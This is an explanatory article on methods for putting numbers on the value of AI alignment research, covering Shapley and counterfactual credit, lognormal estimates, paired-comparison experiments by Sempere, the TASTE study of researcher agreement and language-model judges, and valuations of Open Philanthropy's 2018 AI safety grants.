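# Putting Numbers on the Value of Alignment Research

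## What a number on a piece of alignment research measures

AI alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. Some definitions also cover an AI's goals and values. But scientists do not yet know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's leading systems have, so in practice most researchers work only on behaviour, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the working definition "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". Some researchers train models on human preferences, while others evaluate, monitor or verify what trained models do. A research output is a single finished piece of this work, such as a paper, blog post, dataset or software tool.

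Since about 2015, researchers and funders have tried to put numbers on the value of a research output, a grant or a year of alignment research. The most obvious use for these numbers is in choosing grants. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reports that the Alignment Project, an international fund launched in 2025, gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) gives the number of applications as over 800, so the fund rejected more than nine in ten. Prize-givers also have to decide how much to award for finished work, and a researcher with two job offers has to guess which would lead to more useful work.

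In *Five steps for quantifying speculative interventions*, Sempere (2022) complained that without numbers, people settle such questions by status, personal networks or expert opinion. He wrote the piece at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), which builds estimation tools. He pointed out that nobody knew how much good the last dollar spent on protecting the long-term future did, so funders had no benchmark for judging new grants. He thought the calculations only needed to be better than the intuitions they replaced, but conceded that the effort could be worth nothing if decision-makers ignored the results.

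### Relative and absolute value

A relative value is how many times as valuable one item is as another. An absolute value is measured in some unit, such as a reduction in the probability of a catastrophe. Sempere's simplest recipe for relative values is to take papers on one topic, pick one from about the middle, set its value at 1 and rate the rest against it. An evaluator can do this without judging how much good the middle paper does for the world.

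Ratios also preserve information that absolute figures lose. QURI's *Relative value functions* gives an example with money. Suppose an estimator thinks that giving $1 to an average person is worth between 0.001 and 100 minutes of healthy life, and so puts $5 at 0.005 to 500 minutes. Anyone who treats these as independent guesses will conclude that there is about a one-in-three chance that $1 is worth more than $5. The estimator doesn't believe this, because the uncertainty is about how money converts into health. That uncertainty affects both figures equally and cancels when one is divided by the other, so the ratio can be as narrow as 4.8 to 5. Two papers on the same alignment technique may be similar, in that one is plainly better even though nobody knows how much the technique matters.

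Ratios do not show whether any item on the list is worth funding. A ratio of 3 can describe two helpful projects or two harmful ones, and ratios stop making sense when an item's value may be zero.

### What exactly the number is attached to

An ex ante value is the value an evaluator expects before the results come in, and an ex post value is the one an evaluator assigns afterwards. A grant with a one-in-ten chance of producing something worth 100, and otherwise nothing, has an ex ante value of 10 and an ex post value of either 100 or 0. A funder weighing new applications needs the ex ante value, while a judge awarding a prize normally wants the ex post one. In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere asked six researchers to value grants that Open Philanthropy had made four years earlier. He chose ex post values because estimating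 what one should have expected in 2018 is more complicated and invites hindsight bias.

He also asked about the value of the grants, as distinct from the value of the projects they funded. The two differ if someone else would have funded the project. In that case, the grant may be nearly worthless even if the project is excellent, or its value may come from the influence it gave the funder or from drawing people into a new field.

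Marginal value is the value of one more unit of something, and average value is the total value divided by the number of units. Suppose that 100 researchers together produce work worth 1,000, and that hiring one more would raise the total to 1,002. The average value of a researcher is 10 and the marginal value is 2. A donor deciding whether to fund the extra researcher should use the marginal value. The average value helps in judging whether the field has repaid what it cost. Marginal value is usually lower than average value if researchers take up the best problems first, but it can be higher in a very young field, where a newcomer may make everyone else more productive.

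### Counterfactual and Shapley value

Counterfactual value is the difference between the world with a contribution and the world without it:

counterfactual value of a contributor = value of the world − value of the world without that contributor

The definition works well for a single contributor but gives odd results for several. Suppose two funders must both pay before a project worth 100 can go ahead. If either withdraws, the project fails and the world loses 100, so each funder has a counterfactual value of 100. These values add up to 200, twice what the project is worth.

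The Shapley value, a concept from cooperative game theory, divides the 100 between them. Each contributor's share is the amount they add when they join, averaged over every possible order of joining. If funder A joins first, A adds 0 and B then adds 100. If B joins first, the amounts are reversed. Each funder's Shapley value is therefore (0 + 100) / 2 = 50, and the shares sum to the value of the project. Interchangeable contributors always get equal shares, and a contributor who never adds anything gets zero.

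The choice of method can change what people do, as *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) shows with an example from Rohin Shah. Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project that yields 15 units of good, or each can fund a separate $1,000 project that yields 10. If each calculates counterfactual value and expects the other to join, each values the joint project at 15 and a separate project at 10. Both choose the joint project, which yields 15 units in total, while the two separate projects would have yielded 20. If they use Shapley value instead, each gets credit for only 7.5 units from the joint project, so they choose the separate projects.

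Counterfactual values can also add up to less than the total value produced. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, and either would have done so without the other, so each has a counterfactual value of zero. The Shapley value gives each of them half the credit. The same problem arises when two alignment teams are close to the same result, or when several qualified people apply for one post. For a job that produces 100 units of value and has three equally good applicants who would otherwise be idle, Sempere calculates a Shapley value of 75 for the organisation and 8.33 for each applicant, although each applicant's counterfactual value is zero.

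Cases where another funder would have stepped in fall between these extremes. In one of Sempere's examples, a charity spends $1 million on bednets. If it had not, a government department would have spent $500,000 on them, money that it cannot use for anything else. The charity's counterfactual contribution is $500,000 worth of nets, but its Shapley value is $750,000. The department gets credit for the other $250,000, although it spent nothing.

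Shapley values are a poor guide, however, once other people's choices are fixed. Suppose that Bob has already paid his $1,000 towards the joint project and cannot get it back. Alice can now complete that project, and the world gets 15, or fund her own, and the world gets 10. A naive Shapley calculation still credits her with 7.5 for the first and 10 for the second, so following it would lead her to choose the worse outcome. Counterfactual value is the right measure for one person's decision when everyone else's choices are fixed. Shapley value is suited to dividing credit afterwards and to planning among people who can still coordinate. Shapley values are also laborious to calculate exactly, because every possible group of contributors needs its own value, and twenty contributors can form more than a million groups. Sempere had the participants in his later experiment estimate counterfactual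 values because "estimating the Shapley value is a headache".

Numbers based on different conventions for assigning credit are not comparable. If saving a life requires a $5,000 donation and the help of three other parties, all indispensable, the donor can report a cost of $5,000 per life under the counterfactual convention, or $20,000 under the Shapley convention, which splits the credit equally among the four.

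### Units

Absolute estimates of alignment work mostly refer to existential risk, the probability of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point, so work that lowers the risk from 10% to 9.99% is worth one basis point. A microdoom is a reduction of one in a million, so 100 microdooms make a basis point. Both units measure absolute changes, so halving a 20% risk is worth 1,000 basis points, while halving a 2% risk is worth 100.

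Nobody can observe a basis point of risk reduction, so some evaluators prefer to count quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). A QARY is a year of research labour weighted for the researcher's ability, the relevance of the topic and the timing of the work. It measures the input to research, so estimating the output requires a further assumption.

Dollar values have two meanings. One is willingness to pay, or what a well-informed funder would give for a result. In the write-up of his grants experiment, Sempere used another researcher's estimate that funders should be prepared to pay $100 million to $1 billion for a basis point, or $1 million to $10 million per microdoom. The other is a value in GiveWell-equivalent dollars, the amount that would do as much good if given to the global health charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator.

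An estimator needs a conversion factor to get from one unit to another. GiveWell, for example, has treated saving the life of a child under five as equal to 117 doublings of a person's yearly consumption. Sempere separates uncertainty about how much of something a project achieves from uncertainty about how good that thing is, and puts the second kind in the conversion factor. Each conversion therefore widens the range of the estimate. He also prefers additive units, in which twice the figure means twice the good, because only these let an evaluator add up an organisation's outputs and divide by its budget. Citation indices such as the h-index and scores such as chess ratings can rank people, but they can't be added and divided in this way.

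### Ranges, heavy tails and logarithms

Estimators usually give a range. In Squiggle, a programming language for estimation that QURI develops, typing "1 to 10" produces a lognormal distribution whose 90% interval runs from 1 to 10, meaning that the estimator sees a 5% chance that the true value is below 1 and a 5% chance that it is above 10. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows the ordinary bell curve. The distribution is symmetrical in ratios rather than differences, so the value is as likely to be more than double the median as less than half of it.

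The median of "1 to 10" is therefore √(1 × 10), or about 3.2, because 3.2 is about 3.2 times the lower end and the upper end is about 3.2 times that. The true value has only about a one in five chance of exceeding 5.5, the arithmetic midpoint. The mean is higher than the median because the upper tail pulls it up. It equals e^(μ + σ²/2), where μ is the average of the value's natural logarithm and σ is the logarithm's standard deviation. For "1 to 10", μ is 1.15 and σ is 0.70, so the mean is about 4.0.

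When the range is wide, the mean is far above the median. For a range of "0.1 to 1,000", the median is 10 and the mean is about 500, and the true value has a 92% chance of being below that mean. People who rank projects by expected value, which is the mean, are therefore relying mostly on the high end of the range, where the estimator has the least evidence.

The lognormal distribution suits research partly because the value of a paper is roughly the chance that its result is right, multiplied by the number of people who use it and the difference it makes to their work. Multiplying several uncertain factors tends to produce a lognormal shape. Across a collection of papers or grants, it also tends to produce heavy tails, so that a few items hold most of the total value. Sempere's 2019 essay contains two toy models of 500 projects ranked from best to worst. In one, the value of the project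 at rank k is 0.99^k, and the best ten projects hold about a tenth of the total. In the other, the value is 2/k², and the best project holds 61% of the total and the best ten hold 94%. These figures are invented, but many participants in his grants experiment assigned most of the value to a single grant. If they are right, the accuracy of an evaluator's estimate for the whole portfolio depends mostly on the estimate for that grant.

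Values that spread this widely are easier to handle on a logarithmic scale, where each step is a factor of ten. An estimate ten times too high and one ten times too low then count as equally wrong. For the same reason, evaluators who combine several people's ratios use the geometric mean, which is found by averaging the logarithms and converting back. Suppose one judge thinks paper A is ten times as valuable as paper B, and another thinks the reverse. The ordinary average of 10 and 0.1 makes A about five times as valuable as B, but averaging the ratios of B to A instead makes B about five times as valuable as A. The geometric mean is 1 either way, which rates the papers as equally valuable. It is also less affected by outliers. The ordinary average of 1, 10 and 1,000 is 337, while the geometric mean is about 22.

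The geometric mean limits the influence of very high estimates, which is a drawback if the judge who said 1,000 was the one who understood the paper. It also relies on logarithms, which are defined only for positive numbers. Sempere had not allowed for participants giving some grants a negative value, and the geometric mean distorted the combined results for those grants.

Evaluators have put numbers on alignment research in several ways. Small groups of researchers have compared papers in pairs or valued a list of grants, and practitioners have answered surveys about how much of one good they would trade for another. Modellers have calculated the risk reduced or the research years gained per dollar, sometimes comparing AI safety with other causes. Others have valued finished work through prizes, votes and later reviews, and funders have published some information about what they base their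 decisions on.

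## Experiments that compare research papers in pairs

The simplest way to get relative values is to ask knowledgeable people for them. In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Sempere (2022) reported on six people who each spent one to two hours comparing 15 documents. "EA" stands for effective altruism, a movement whose members look for the most effective ways of doing good. The participants were Fin Moorhouse, Gavin Leech, Jaime Sevilla, Linch Zhang, Misha Yagudin and Ozzie Gooen. The documents ranged from a comment on the movement's online forum to Claude Shannon's "The Mathematical Theory of Communication", the founding text of information theory.

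Sempere hoped to turn the group's combined answers into a unit of research value. Forecasters could then predict how valuable the group would find a new project, and funders could pay for it accordingly. He estimated that these six people would in any case steer several million dollars over time, by advising funds and influencing other funders.

### How the app turned answers into a scale

Sempere's app showed two documents at a time and asked how many times as valuable the first was as the second. A participant could answer 10, for example, or 0.01. The app chose the pairs by merge sort, a standard sorting method that splits a list into small groups, sorts each group, and then merges the groups by comparing the items at the top of each. For 15 documents this takes between 28 and 45 of the 105 possible comparisons, so participants had roughly one to four minutes per question.

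The app used merge sort, so it never asked about a pair whose order already followed from earlier answers, and no participant could rate A above B, B above C and C above A. The sizes of the ratios could still be inconsistent, because 14 well-chosen answers are enough to place 15 documents on a scale and the app collected at least twice that many.

To build the scale, Sempere gave one document a value of 1. He chose "Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law", a paper on the ways in which a measure stops working once somebody optimises for it, which grew out of a blog post that had won a prize for alignment research. He thought its quality very high but not unattainably so, and it sat near the middle of the list. He then looked for every monotonic path from each other document to this one, meaning every chain of answers that only goes up in value or only goes down. His worked example has three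 paths from a document B to the reference A:

- The first path runs through documents X and Y. The stated ratios are 3 for B to X, 2 for X to Y and 10 for Y to A, which multiply to 60.
- The second runs through a document N, with ratios of 5 for B to N and 4 for N to A, which multiply to 20.
- The third is the direct comparison of B with A, where the answer was 25.

The geometric mean of the three is (60 × 20 × 25)^(1/3), or about 31. Sempere also used the geometric mean to combine the six researchers' values for each document.

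Because the Goodhart paper's value is fixed at 1, all six researchers appear to agree about it, and anyone who thinks unusually highly of it will seem to have a low opinion of the other fourteen documents. Sempere noted that an evaluator could use several reference documents, which would also show how much people disagree about each of them.

### Similar orderings, very different ratios

The six researchers ranked the documents in a fairly similar order. Zhang gave a high rank to his own forum question about useful low-information priors, which the others rated lower, but he was among the harsher judges of another of his pieces. Moorhouse rated a database of organisations working on existential risk and the long-term future more highly than the others did. The group also disagreed about a document called "Reversals in Psychology".

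The ratios varied much more. Moorhouse judged the most valuable document to be worth about 126,000 times as much as the least valuable (5.1 orders of magnitude), while Leech's ratio was about 4 trillion (12.6 orders of magnitude). The average spread across the six was 7.6 orders of magnitude. Such differences matter to a funder even when the order is the same. If the 15 values were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, the top document would hold 57% of the total value under Moorhouse's spread and 87% under Leech's.

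Individual researchers also contradicted themselves. Yagudin rated one document 2 times as valuable as a second, the second 100 times as valuable as a third, and the third 2 times as valuable as a fourth. Those ratings make the first document 400 times as valuable as the fourth, but when he compared the two directly, he said 33. Leech took particular care to be consistent and mostly succeeded, but two documents in his answers differed in value by a factor of 10 according to one chain of comparisons and 50,000 according to another.

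The differing spreads also affect the combined scale, because in a geometric mean the researcher with the widest spread has the most influence over the documents at the top and bottom. Vasco Grilo, a commenter, proposed converting each person's answers to z-scores, which would give everybody the same average and spread. That would equalise their influence but erase the disagreement about whether the best document is a hundred thousand or a trillion times as valuable as the worst. For his next version, Sempere chose to use each researcher's estimate of each document's share of the total value.

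### Why the answers differed

Zhang explained that he had very little intuition for the counterfactual impact of research unless he had thought about the case in depth. He thinks impact is heavy-tailed and depends on whether specific chains of events occur. A blog post may matter because it brought a few particular people into a field, and a report because one funder changed a decision after reading it. The effect of information theory might depend on whether its early arrival led to more dangerous or less dangerous approaches to AI. Nobody can trace such effects in a few minutes per question. Zhang joked that this might just be an excuse for his poor orderings.

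Leech, by contrast, defended his enormous range as simple arithmetic. He compared a wiki stub with *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the risks of advanced AI. He estimated that the stub had 100,000 times fewer readers, dealt with an issue over 1,000 times less important and contained 1,000 times fewer new points, a combined difference of 11 orders of magnitude. Each factor is plausible as a rough guess, but if all three were ten times too large, the result would be 1,000 times too large. Another commenter, Hauke Hillebrandt, cited an essay arguing that many charities differ in cost-effectiveness by at most 10 to 100 times, and by less than about 5 times within one field. Single documents may well vary more than charities, but Leech's range is ten orders of magnitude wider.

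Some of the disagreement arose because participants were unsure what "value" meant. After they told Sempere this, he concluded that a repeat should specify counterfactual, Shapley or total value. The choice could change the answer for Shannon's paper by a large factor if somebody else would soon have published the theory. David Reinstein, who was working on metrics for The Unjournal, a research evaluation project, argued in 2023 that multiplying the chance that a result is true by its value if true fits empirical work badly, because a good study usually narrows an estimate without proving anything. He suggested measuring how much the research improves the best available decision, but conceded that this would miss its influence on other researchers.

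Leech recommended that participants discuss the ratings they disagreed on most and then answer again. He expected more agreement the second time, because he thought most large gaps came from a fact that one person knew and another didn't, such as how many buyers of a book had read it. A commenter called So-Low Growth cited research from the economics of science in which evaluators became more conservative after sharing their views, because they gave more weight to each other's criticism than to praise. Leech accepted this risk and suggested keeping the original answers, so that the size of each change would show how fragile the person's first opinion was.

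Sempere thought the experiment could be read in two ways. If each researcher knows something and adds random noise, averaging many comparisons improves the estimate. If the researchers have no settled view of the documents' value, averaging their answers produces a figure that looks precise but means little. He became more sceptical of the combined scale and put off building a forecasting system on it until he had better methods. He also guessed that funders' preferences are just as inconsistent, so even a crude tool would be useful for checking them. Later in 2022 he tried the method again in his experiment on Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants. In November 2023 a reader reported that the link to the app no longer worked.

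### Fitting all the answers at once

Path averaging treats a chain of three guesses as equal in reliability to one direct answer. Commenting on Sempere's post, Ryan Carey suggested a method without this flaw. He would give each document a position on a logarithmic scale and choose the positions that minimise the squared differences between the gaps on the scale and the gaps that participants stated. In October 2022 the statistician Jonas Moss published a statistical model for experiments of this kind, in which each answer is the difference between two hidden values plus an error:

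log(stated ratio of i to j) = value of i − value of j + error

The values here are logarithms, and the errors average zero, with a typical size of σ. Ordinary least-squares regression can then estimate the values, with one document fixed at 0. A larger estimate of σ means a less consistent judge, and Sempere had wanted to measure this inconsistency for each participant.

The idea goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who proposed in 1927 that people comparing two things place each on a hidden scale, with some random error each time. Thurstone used data on which of two things people judged greater, while Moss's model also uses the size of the stated ratio.

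A small case shows how the method works. Suppose a judge says that A is 10 times as valuable as B and that B is 10 times as valuable as C, but says in a direct comparison that A is only 20 times as valuable as C. In base-10 logarithms the three stated gaps are 1, 1 and 1.30. Put C at 0 and call the positions of the other two documents a and b. The regression minimises

(a − b − 1)² + (b − 1)² + (a − 1.30)²

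The minimum is where b = a/2 and 2a − b = 2.30, so a is 1.53 and b is 0.77. This makes A about 34 times as valuable as C. Taking the geometric mean of the two paths' estimates instead gives √(100 × 20), or about 45.

Least squares gives the lower figure because it puts more weight on the direct answer. The chain from A to C contains two errors and the direct answer only one, so the chain has twice the variance and gets half the weight. The estimate is therefore (2 × 1.30 + 2) / 3 = 1.53. The gap between the methods grows as the paths get longer. For Yagudin's 400 and 33 alone, path averaging gives 115 and least squares gives 62.

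The model also gives a rough idea of how large his errors were. The four answers in that contradiction disagree by a factor of 12. If the errors are independent and of similar size, this is typical of someone whose answers are each off by a factor of about 3.5. One contradiction is weak evidence, but it suggests why the app should ask more questions than it strictly needs. Hillebrandt had proposed shortening the procedure by assuming that ratios multiply consistently. With errors of this size, a single chain of 14 answers from the top of the list to the bottom would typically be off by a factor of about 100, and there would be no extra answers to check it against.

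However, the assumption that errors are independent is doubtful, because participants remember what they said earlier, and Leech deliberately made his answers agree with one another. A judge who does this will have a small σ and can still be badly wrong. The regression also cannot detect a mistake that affects every comparison in the same way, such as an inflated view of how many people read forum posts. Zhang's complaint was about errors of that kind, which more questions of the same type would not reduce.

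### Whether AI safety researchers agree on proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) ran a larger exercise entirely within AI safety, though they did not ask for ratios. Their paper, *TASTE*, tests whether AI models can judge safety research. The project came from Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude models. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 research proposals by people in Anthropic's fellowship programme and had it work out what questions might have motivated them, to use as prompts. After discarding weak prompts and adding some of their own, they had 45, and the model wrote 135 new proposals in response.

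Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience then scored the proposals from 1 to 5. For each prompt, four of them scored the three proposals, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Baig and colleagues checked how often a preference implied by one researcher's scores matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not joined that discussion. Random choices would agree half the time.

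| Confidence the researcher reported | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Before discussion, experienced researchers agreed about as often as they would by chance. Discussion did not raise agreement overall, only where researchers said they were strongly confident, and that figure comes from just 65 comparisons. The result doesn't refute Leech's prediction that the people in a conversation would converge, because the table records their agreement with outsiders. But it does suggest that two people can reach a shared view through discussion that other experts don't hold.

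For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten appearances. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals, with agreement of 77%. The two proposals in a pair often came from different prompts with different judges, so they calculated this figure by comparing a score for each proposal from one of the other researchers. On the 50 pairs where a single outside researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Both figures describe relatively easy cases. A grant committee also has to decide hard cases, for which the 53% is a better guide.

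The researchers recorded the discussions, and a language model sorted the causes of disagreement. In 23% of cases, the two people had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. In 21%, they weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently, or combined them differently. In 17%, one person had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Another 11% came from confusing text or doubt about how closely a proposal should answer its prompt. More careful reading and better background information could remove perhaps a third of the disagreement, but more than two-fifths came from differences in belief or values that an evaluator would have to keep.

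Most of the judgments that Sempere's participants tried to express do not fit on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 5 meant that a proposal was comparable to one from a full-time safety researcher, and a 1 meant that it resembled typical output from a language model. Nobody could use this scale to record that one proposal was worth a thousand times as much as another.

### Language models as judges

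Baig and colleagues also gave the 92 pairs to 19 AI models and counted how often each one chose the proposal that the confident researcher preferred. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, at 60%, but the margin of error for each model is about 10 percentage points either way, so even this result is only narrowly above guessing. The other models scored as low as about 41%, and all of their scores were within the range that chance could produce. Fable 5 scored 48% when it used little computation per question and 60% at the maximum setting.

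Two biases explain some of the errors. Some models changed the probability they gave to a proposal by as much as 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places. Models also rewarded proposals for answering the prompt closely, although they, like the human judges, were instructed not to dwell on this. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts, but its overall result implies that it got only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a prompt right. When the researchers removed the prompt, models did 17 points better on those 18 pairs.

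Readers on the forum LessWrong objected to the comparison in *TASTE* between models and human researchers, because only the researchers had discussed their answers. One commenter calculated that each researcher spent only about ten minutes per proposal, and complained that the models used few tokens and could not search the web. One of the researchers behind the test replied that a capable reasoning model should be able to make better use of its own thinking time than of a staged discussion. But he accepted that it would be fairer to say the models did worse than pairs of researchers who had talked to each other.

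Other projects use citations rather than expert opinion as the answer key. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* (2025) introduced TastyBench, a test based on 38 papers from early 2024 about improving language models through reinforcement learning. Its makers ranked the papers by how fast they gained citations over 15 months. They then had models choose between two papers at a time, based on a summary of each paper's core idea, and compared the resulting ranking with the citation ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1, all of which have since had stronger successors, did about equally badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.525 after reading the full introduction and methods sections, which often reveal how well the work turned out. The makers had no human score for comparison, and they consider citation speed a flawed measure.

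*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) takes the same approach on a much larger scale. The researchers trained a judge model on about 700,000 pairs of higher-cited and lower-cited abstracts, then used its verdicts to train a second model to propose research ideas. To test whether the ideas had improved, they had three other language models vote on which had more potential impact. *SciImpact* (2026) tests several kinds of impact separately, for example by asking which of two papers from the same field won a best-paper award. Neither citations nor awards measure a paper's value to an alignment funder. A training method that makes AI systems more capable but no safer may be cited very often, and some funders would give it a negative value.

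Preferences stated by scientists seem to be hard to predict in other fields too. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes models trained to predict which of two AI-generated hypotheses a scientist had scored higher. The best of them was right about 61% of the time. The researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, the usual tool for data that record only which item won:

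probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

The Bradley–Terry model resembles Moss's equation, since both depend on the difference between two hidden scores. But the difference in Bradley–Terry scores measures how reliably A beats B, not how many times as valuable A is. If every judge prefers Shannon's paper to a forum comment, the gap in scores will be large, but it would be the same whether the paper were a thousand or a billion times as valuable, which is the question on which Moorhouse and Leech differed.

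Prompts for comparing papers in pairs can be very simple. In *From Replication to Redesign* (2025), the researchers told a language model that it was a senior reviewer for a machine learning conference and could accept only one of two papers. *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking* (2026) trains a model to make these choices, mostly between papers on related topics, and merges the results into one ranking. But comparison in pairs may not be the best way to order papers. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, tested whether the extra work improves the ordering, using three models and 232 papers submitted to the 2025 edition of ICLR, a large machine learning conference. Asking a model to rate each paper separately produced an ordering that matched the human reviewers' scores as well as comparing pairs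 did.

Nearly all of the separate ratings fell above the threshold for acceptance, so Huang and Zhou adjusted them to match the proportion of papers that reviewers really accept. The adjusted ratings agreed with the reviewers better than rankings built with Elo, the system used for chess players, and needed 24% as many calls to the model. Their finding concerns models and conference reviews, so it doesn't show that people estimating the value of alignment research would do equally well without comparing papers in pairs. Sempere's participants were also trying to estimate the size of the gaps in value, which conference scores don't measure.

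In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026), researchers showed eight models 80 pairs of possible next steps, each with the context of a paper whose authors had recommended one of the two. In some pairs, models preferred the other step regardless of the order in which the two were shown, and different models often shared this preference. The researchers could not explain it by simple similarity between the texts. The models might have been wrong or might have picked the better step, and there is no way to tell which because nobody carried out the two projects.

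In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments, predicted whether each would pass a threshold and ranked the five by how worthwhile they were. Separate AI agents then attempted all 415 experiments, and three models audited the results. The auditors favoured the top-ranked experiment more often than a random choice, but Kanke found no evidence that it was a better choice than the one the model had written down first.

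The auditors in this study were language models too, so they may share the biases of the models they audited. However, judging work after the results come in does seem to make a difference. Kanke cites research by Si and colleagues in which experts, comparing ideas blind, rated those from language models as more novel than those from people. The models' advantage disappeared when researchers carried the ideas out. He also cites a 2026 assessment of AI agents inside four leading AI companies, in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found no evidence that any of the four relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

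## An experiment that valued nine AI safety grants by several methods

Sempere's comparison of 15 documents did not settle whether researchers have a stable opinion of what a piece of work is worth. His second experiment, published in September 2022, was a better test because each participant valued the same items by more than one method. The items were nine grants that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, made in 2018 to reduce risks from AI. He chose 2018 because it was long enough ago for some results to be visible.

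### The grants, the participants and the question

| Grant | Amount | Group in Sempere's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Scholarships for Michael Cohen and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov | about $159,000 | Abstract alignment research |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute, programme to retrain people for AI safety work | $150,000 | Abstract alignment research |
| Ought, general support | $525,000 | Prosaic alignment research |
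| Stanford University, machine learning security | $100,000 | Prosaic alignment research |
| Oxford University, research on the global politics of AI | $429,770 | AI governance |
| UC Berkeley, AI safety research | $1,145,000 | Seeking influence |
| Open Phil AI Fellowship, 2018 class | $1,135,000 | Seeking influence |
| Wilson Center, AI policy seminars | $400,000 | Seeking influence |
| AI Impacts, general support | $100,000 | Seeking clarity |

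"Prosaic" alignment research studies systems built with current machine learning methods, and work that seeks clarity tries to answer questions that help other people choose what to do. Sempere's list of amounts omits the scholarships, although his participants valued them. The table's amount for them comes from Open Philanthropy, which paid the two students' fees, living expenses and travel over two years. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* now lists the fellowship at $1,245,000, $110,000 more than Sempere's figure. The fellowship supports seven doctoral students, chosen from more than 180 applicants. On Sempere's figures, the nine grants cost about $4.1 million.

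He recruited friends and colleagues whose judgment he trusted and who already knew something about AI safety and Open Philanthropy's grants, because anybody else would have needed too long to read up. Gavin Leech, Misha Yagudin, Ozzie Gooen and Jaime Sevilla had taken part in the first experiment, and Daniel Filan and an anonymous participant joined them. People from one circle share many sources and assumptions, so agreement among these six is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be.

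Sempere asked the participants for the relative, ex post, counterfactual value of each grant, and they answered with lognormal ranges such as "10 to 100". Dividing each value by the grant's cost gives its relative cost-effectiveness.

He later noticed two gaps in his instructions. He meant a grant that changed nothing to score 0, but he never told participants to ignore what the money could have done elsewhere. Anyone who counted that lost opportunity would have given the same grant a negative score. He also could not remember saying whether a range should describe a grant's actual value or its expected value. If a line of research has an 80% chance of being useless and a 20% chance of being worth 100, the range for its actual value should be very wide because that value is either 0 or 100, while the range for its expected value of 20 can be narrow.

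A commenter who raised a similar case thought Sempere should have asked for single numbers, since nobody could be sure what the ranges meant. Sempere replied that ranges reveal disagreements that single numbers hide, and that they let a funder calculate the value of gathering more information.

### From paired comparisons to a hundred points

Participants spent 10 to 30 minutes on a briefing that Sempere had written about the grants, then 20 to 40 minutes making two separate sets of estimates.

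For the first set they used the same app as before, comparing grants two at a time but now entering ranges. One participant gave 20 answers, with reasons of a line or two. That participant rated AI Impacts far above Ought because its work had been more successful, or more useful for the participant's own research. The answers also contradicted each other, as Yagudin's had in the first experiment. The participant put the fellowship at 10 to 20 times the value of the AI Impacts grant, and the Oxford grant at 20 to 50 times the value of the fellowship. Multiplying those ranges makes the Oxford grant about 250 to 800 times as valuable as the AI Impacts grant, with a median near 450. But when comparing the two directly, the participant answered 20 to 100.

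The second set of estimates used what Sempere called a hierarchical tree. He sorted the grants into the five groups in the table and made one grant in each group the reference for the others. Participants compared every other grant with its group's reference, and then compared each group with one year of work by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped to develop the method of training models on human preferences. To value the Wilson Center seminars, for example, the program multiplied two answers:

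value of the seminars = (seminars ÷ Berkeley grant) × (Berkeley grant ÷ one year of Christiano's work)

The tree needs only nine ranges for nine grants, and its answers cannot contradict each other because none of them overlap. But it gives an evaluator no way to detect a mistake. If a participant overrates the Berkeley grant relative to Christiano's work, the estimated values of all three grants aimed at gaining influence rise together.

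Sempere put the percentage by which the work reduces existential risk at the top of the tree and asked some participants for a best guess. The one answer he displayed was 0.03% for a year of Christiano's work, which is 3 basis points or 300 microdooms. A single guess like this converts every relative value in the tree into an absolute one. A grant that the participant considered worth a tenth of a year of Christiano's work would be worth 30 microdooms. If the guess for Christiano is ten times too high, the figure for the grant is also ten times too high.

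Participants next saw their two sets of results side by side and gave a first best guess of each grant's value. Sempere scaled the guesses so that each person's added up to 100. One participant's scaled values were 71 for the Oxford grant and 21.2 for the scholarships, a ratio of 3.3. But the Oxford grant cost 2.7 times as much, so by this estimate it was only about 1.2 times as valuable per dollar. A funder deciding which kind of grant to repeat would care more about value per dollar.

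About a month later the group met for an hour and went through the grants, discussing the ones they disagreed on. Each person then divided roughly 100 points among the nine grants. Some found this easier and less painful than comparing pairs.

### How often one person's two estimates disagreed

The app and the tree often gave incompatible results for the same person and grant, which surprised Sempere. Five participants used both methods on nine grants, producing 45 pairs of 90% intervals. In 19 pairs (42%), the two intervals did not overlap. One participant had non-overlapping intervals for six of the nine grants, and another for only one.

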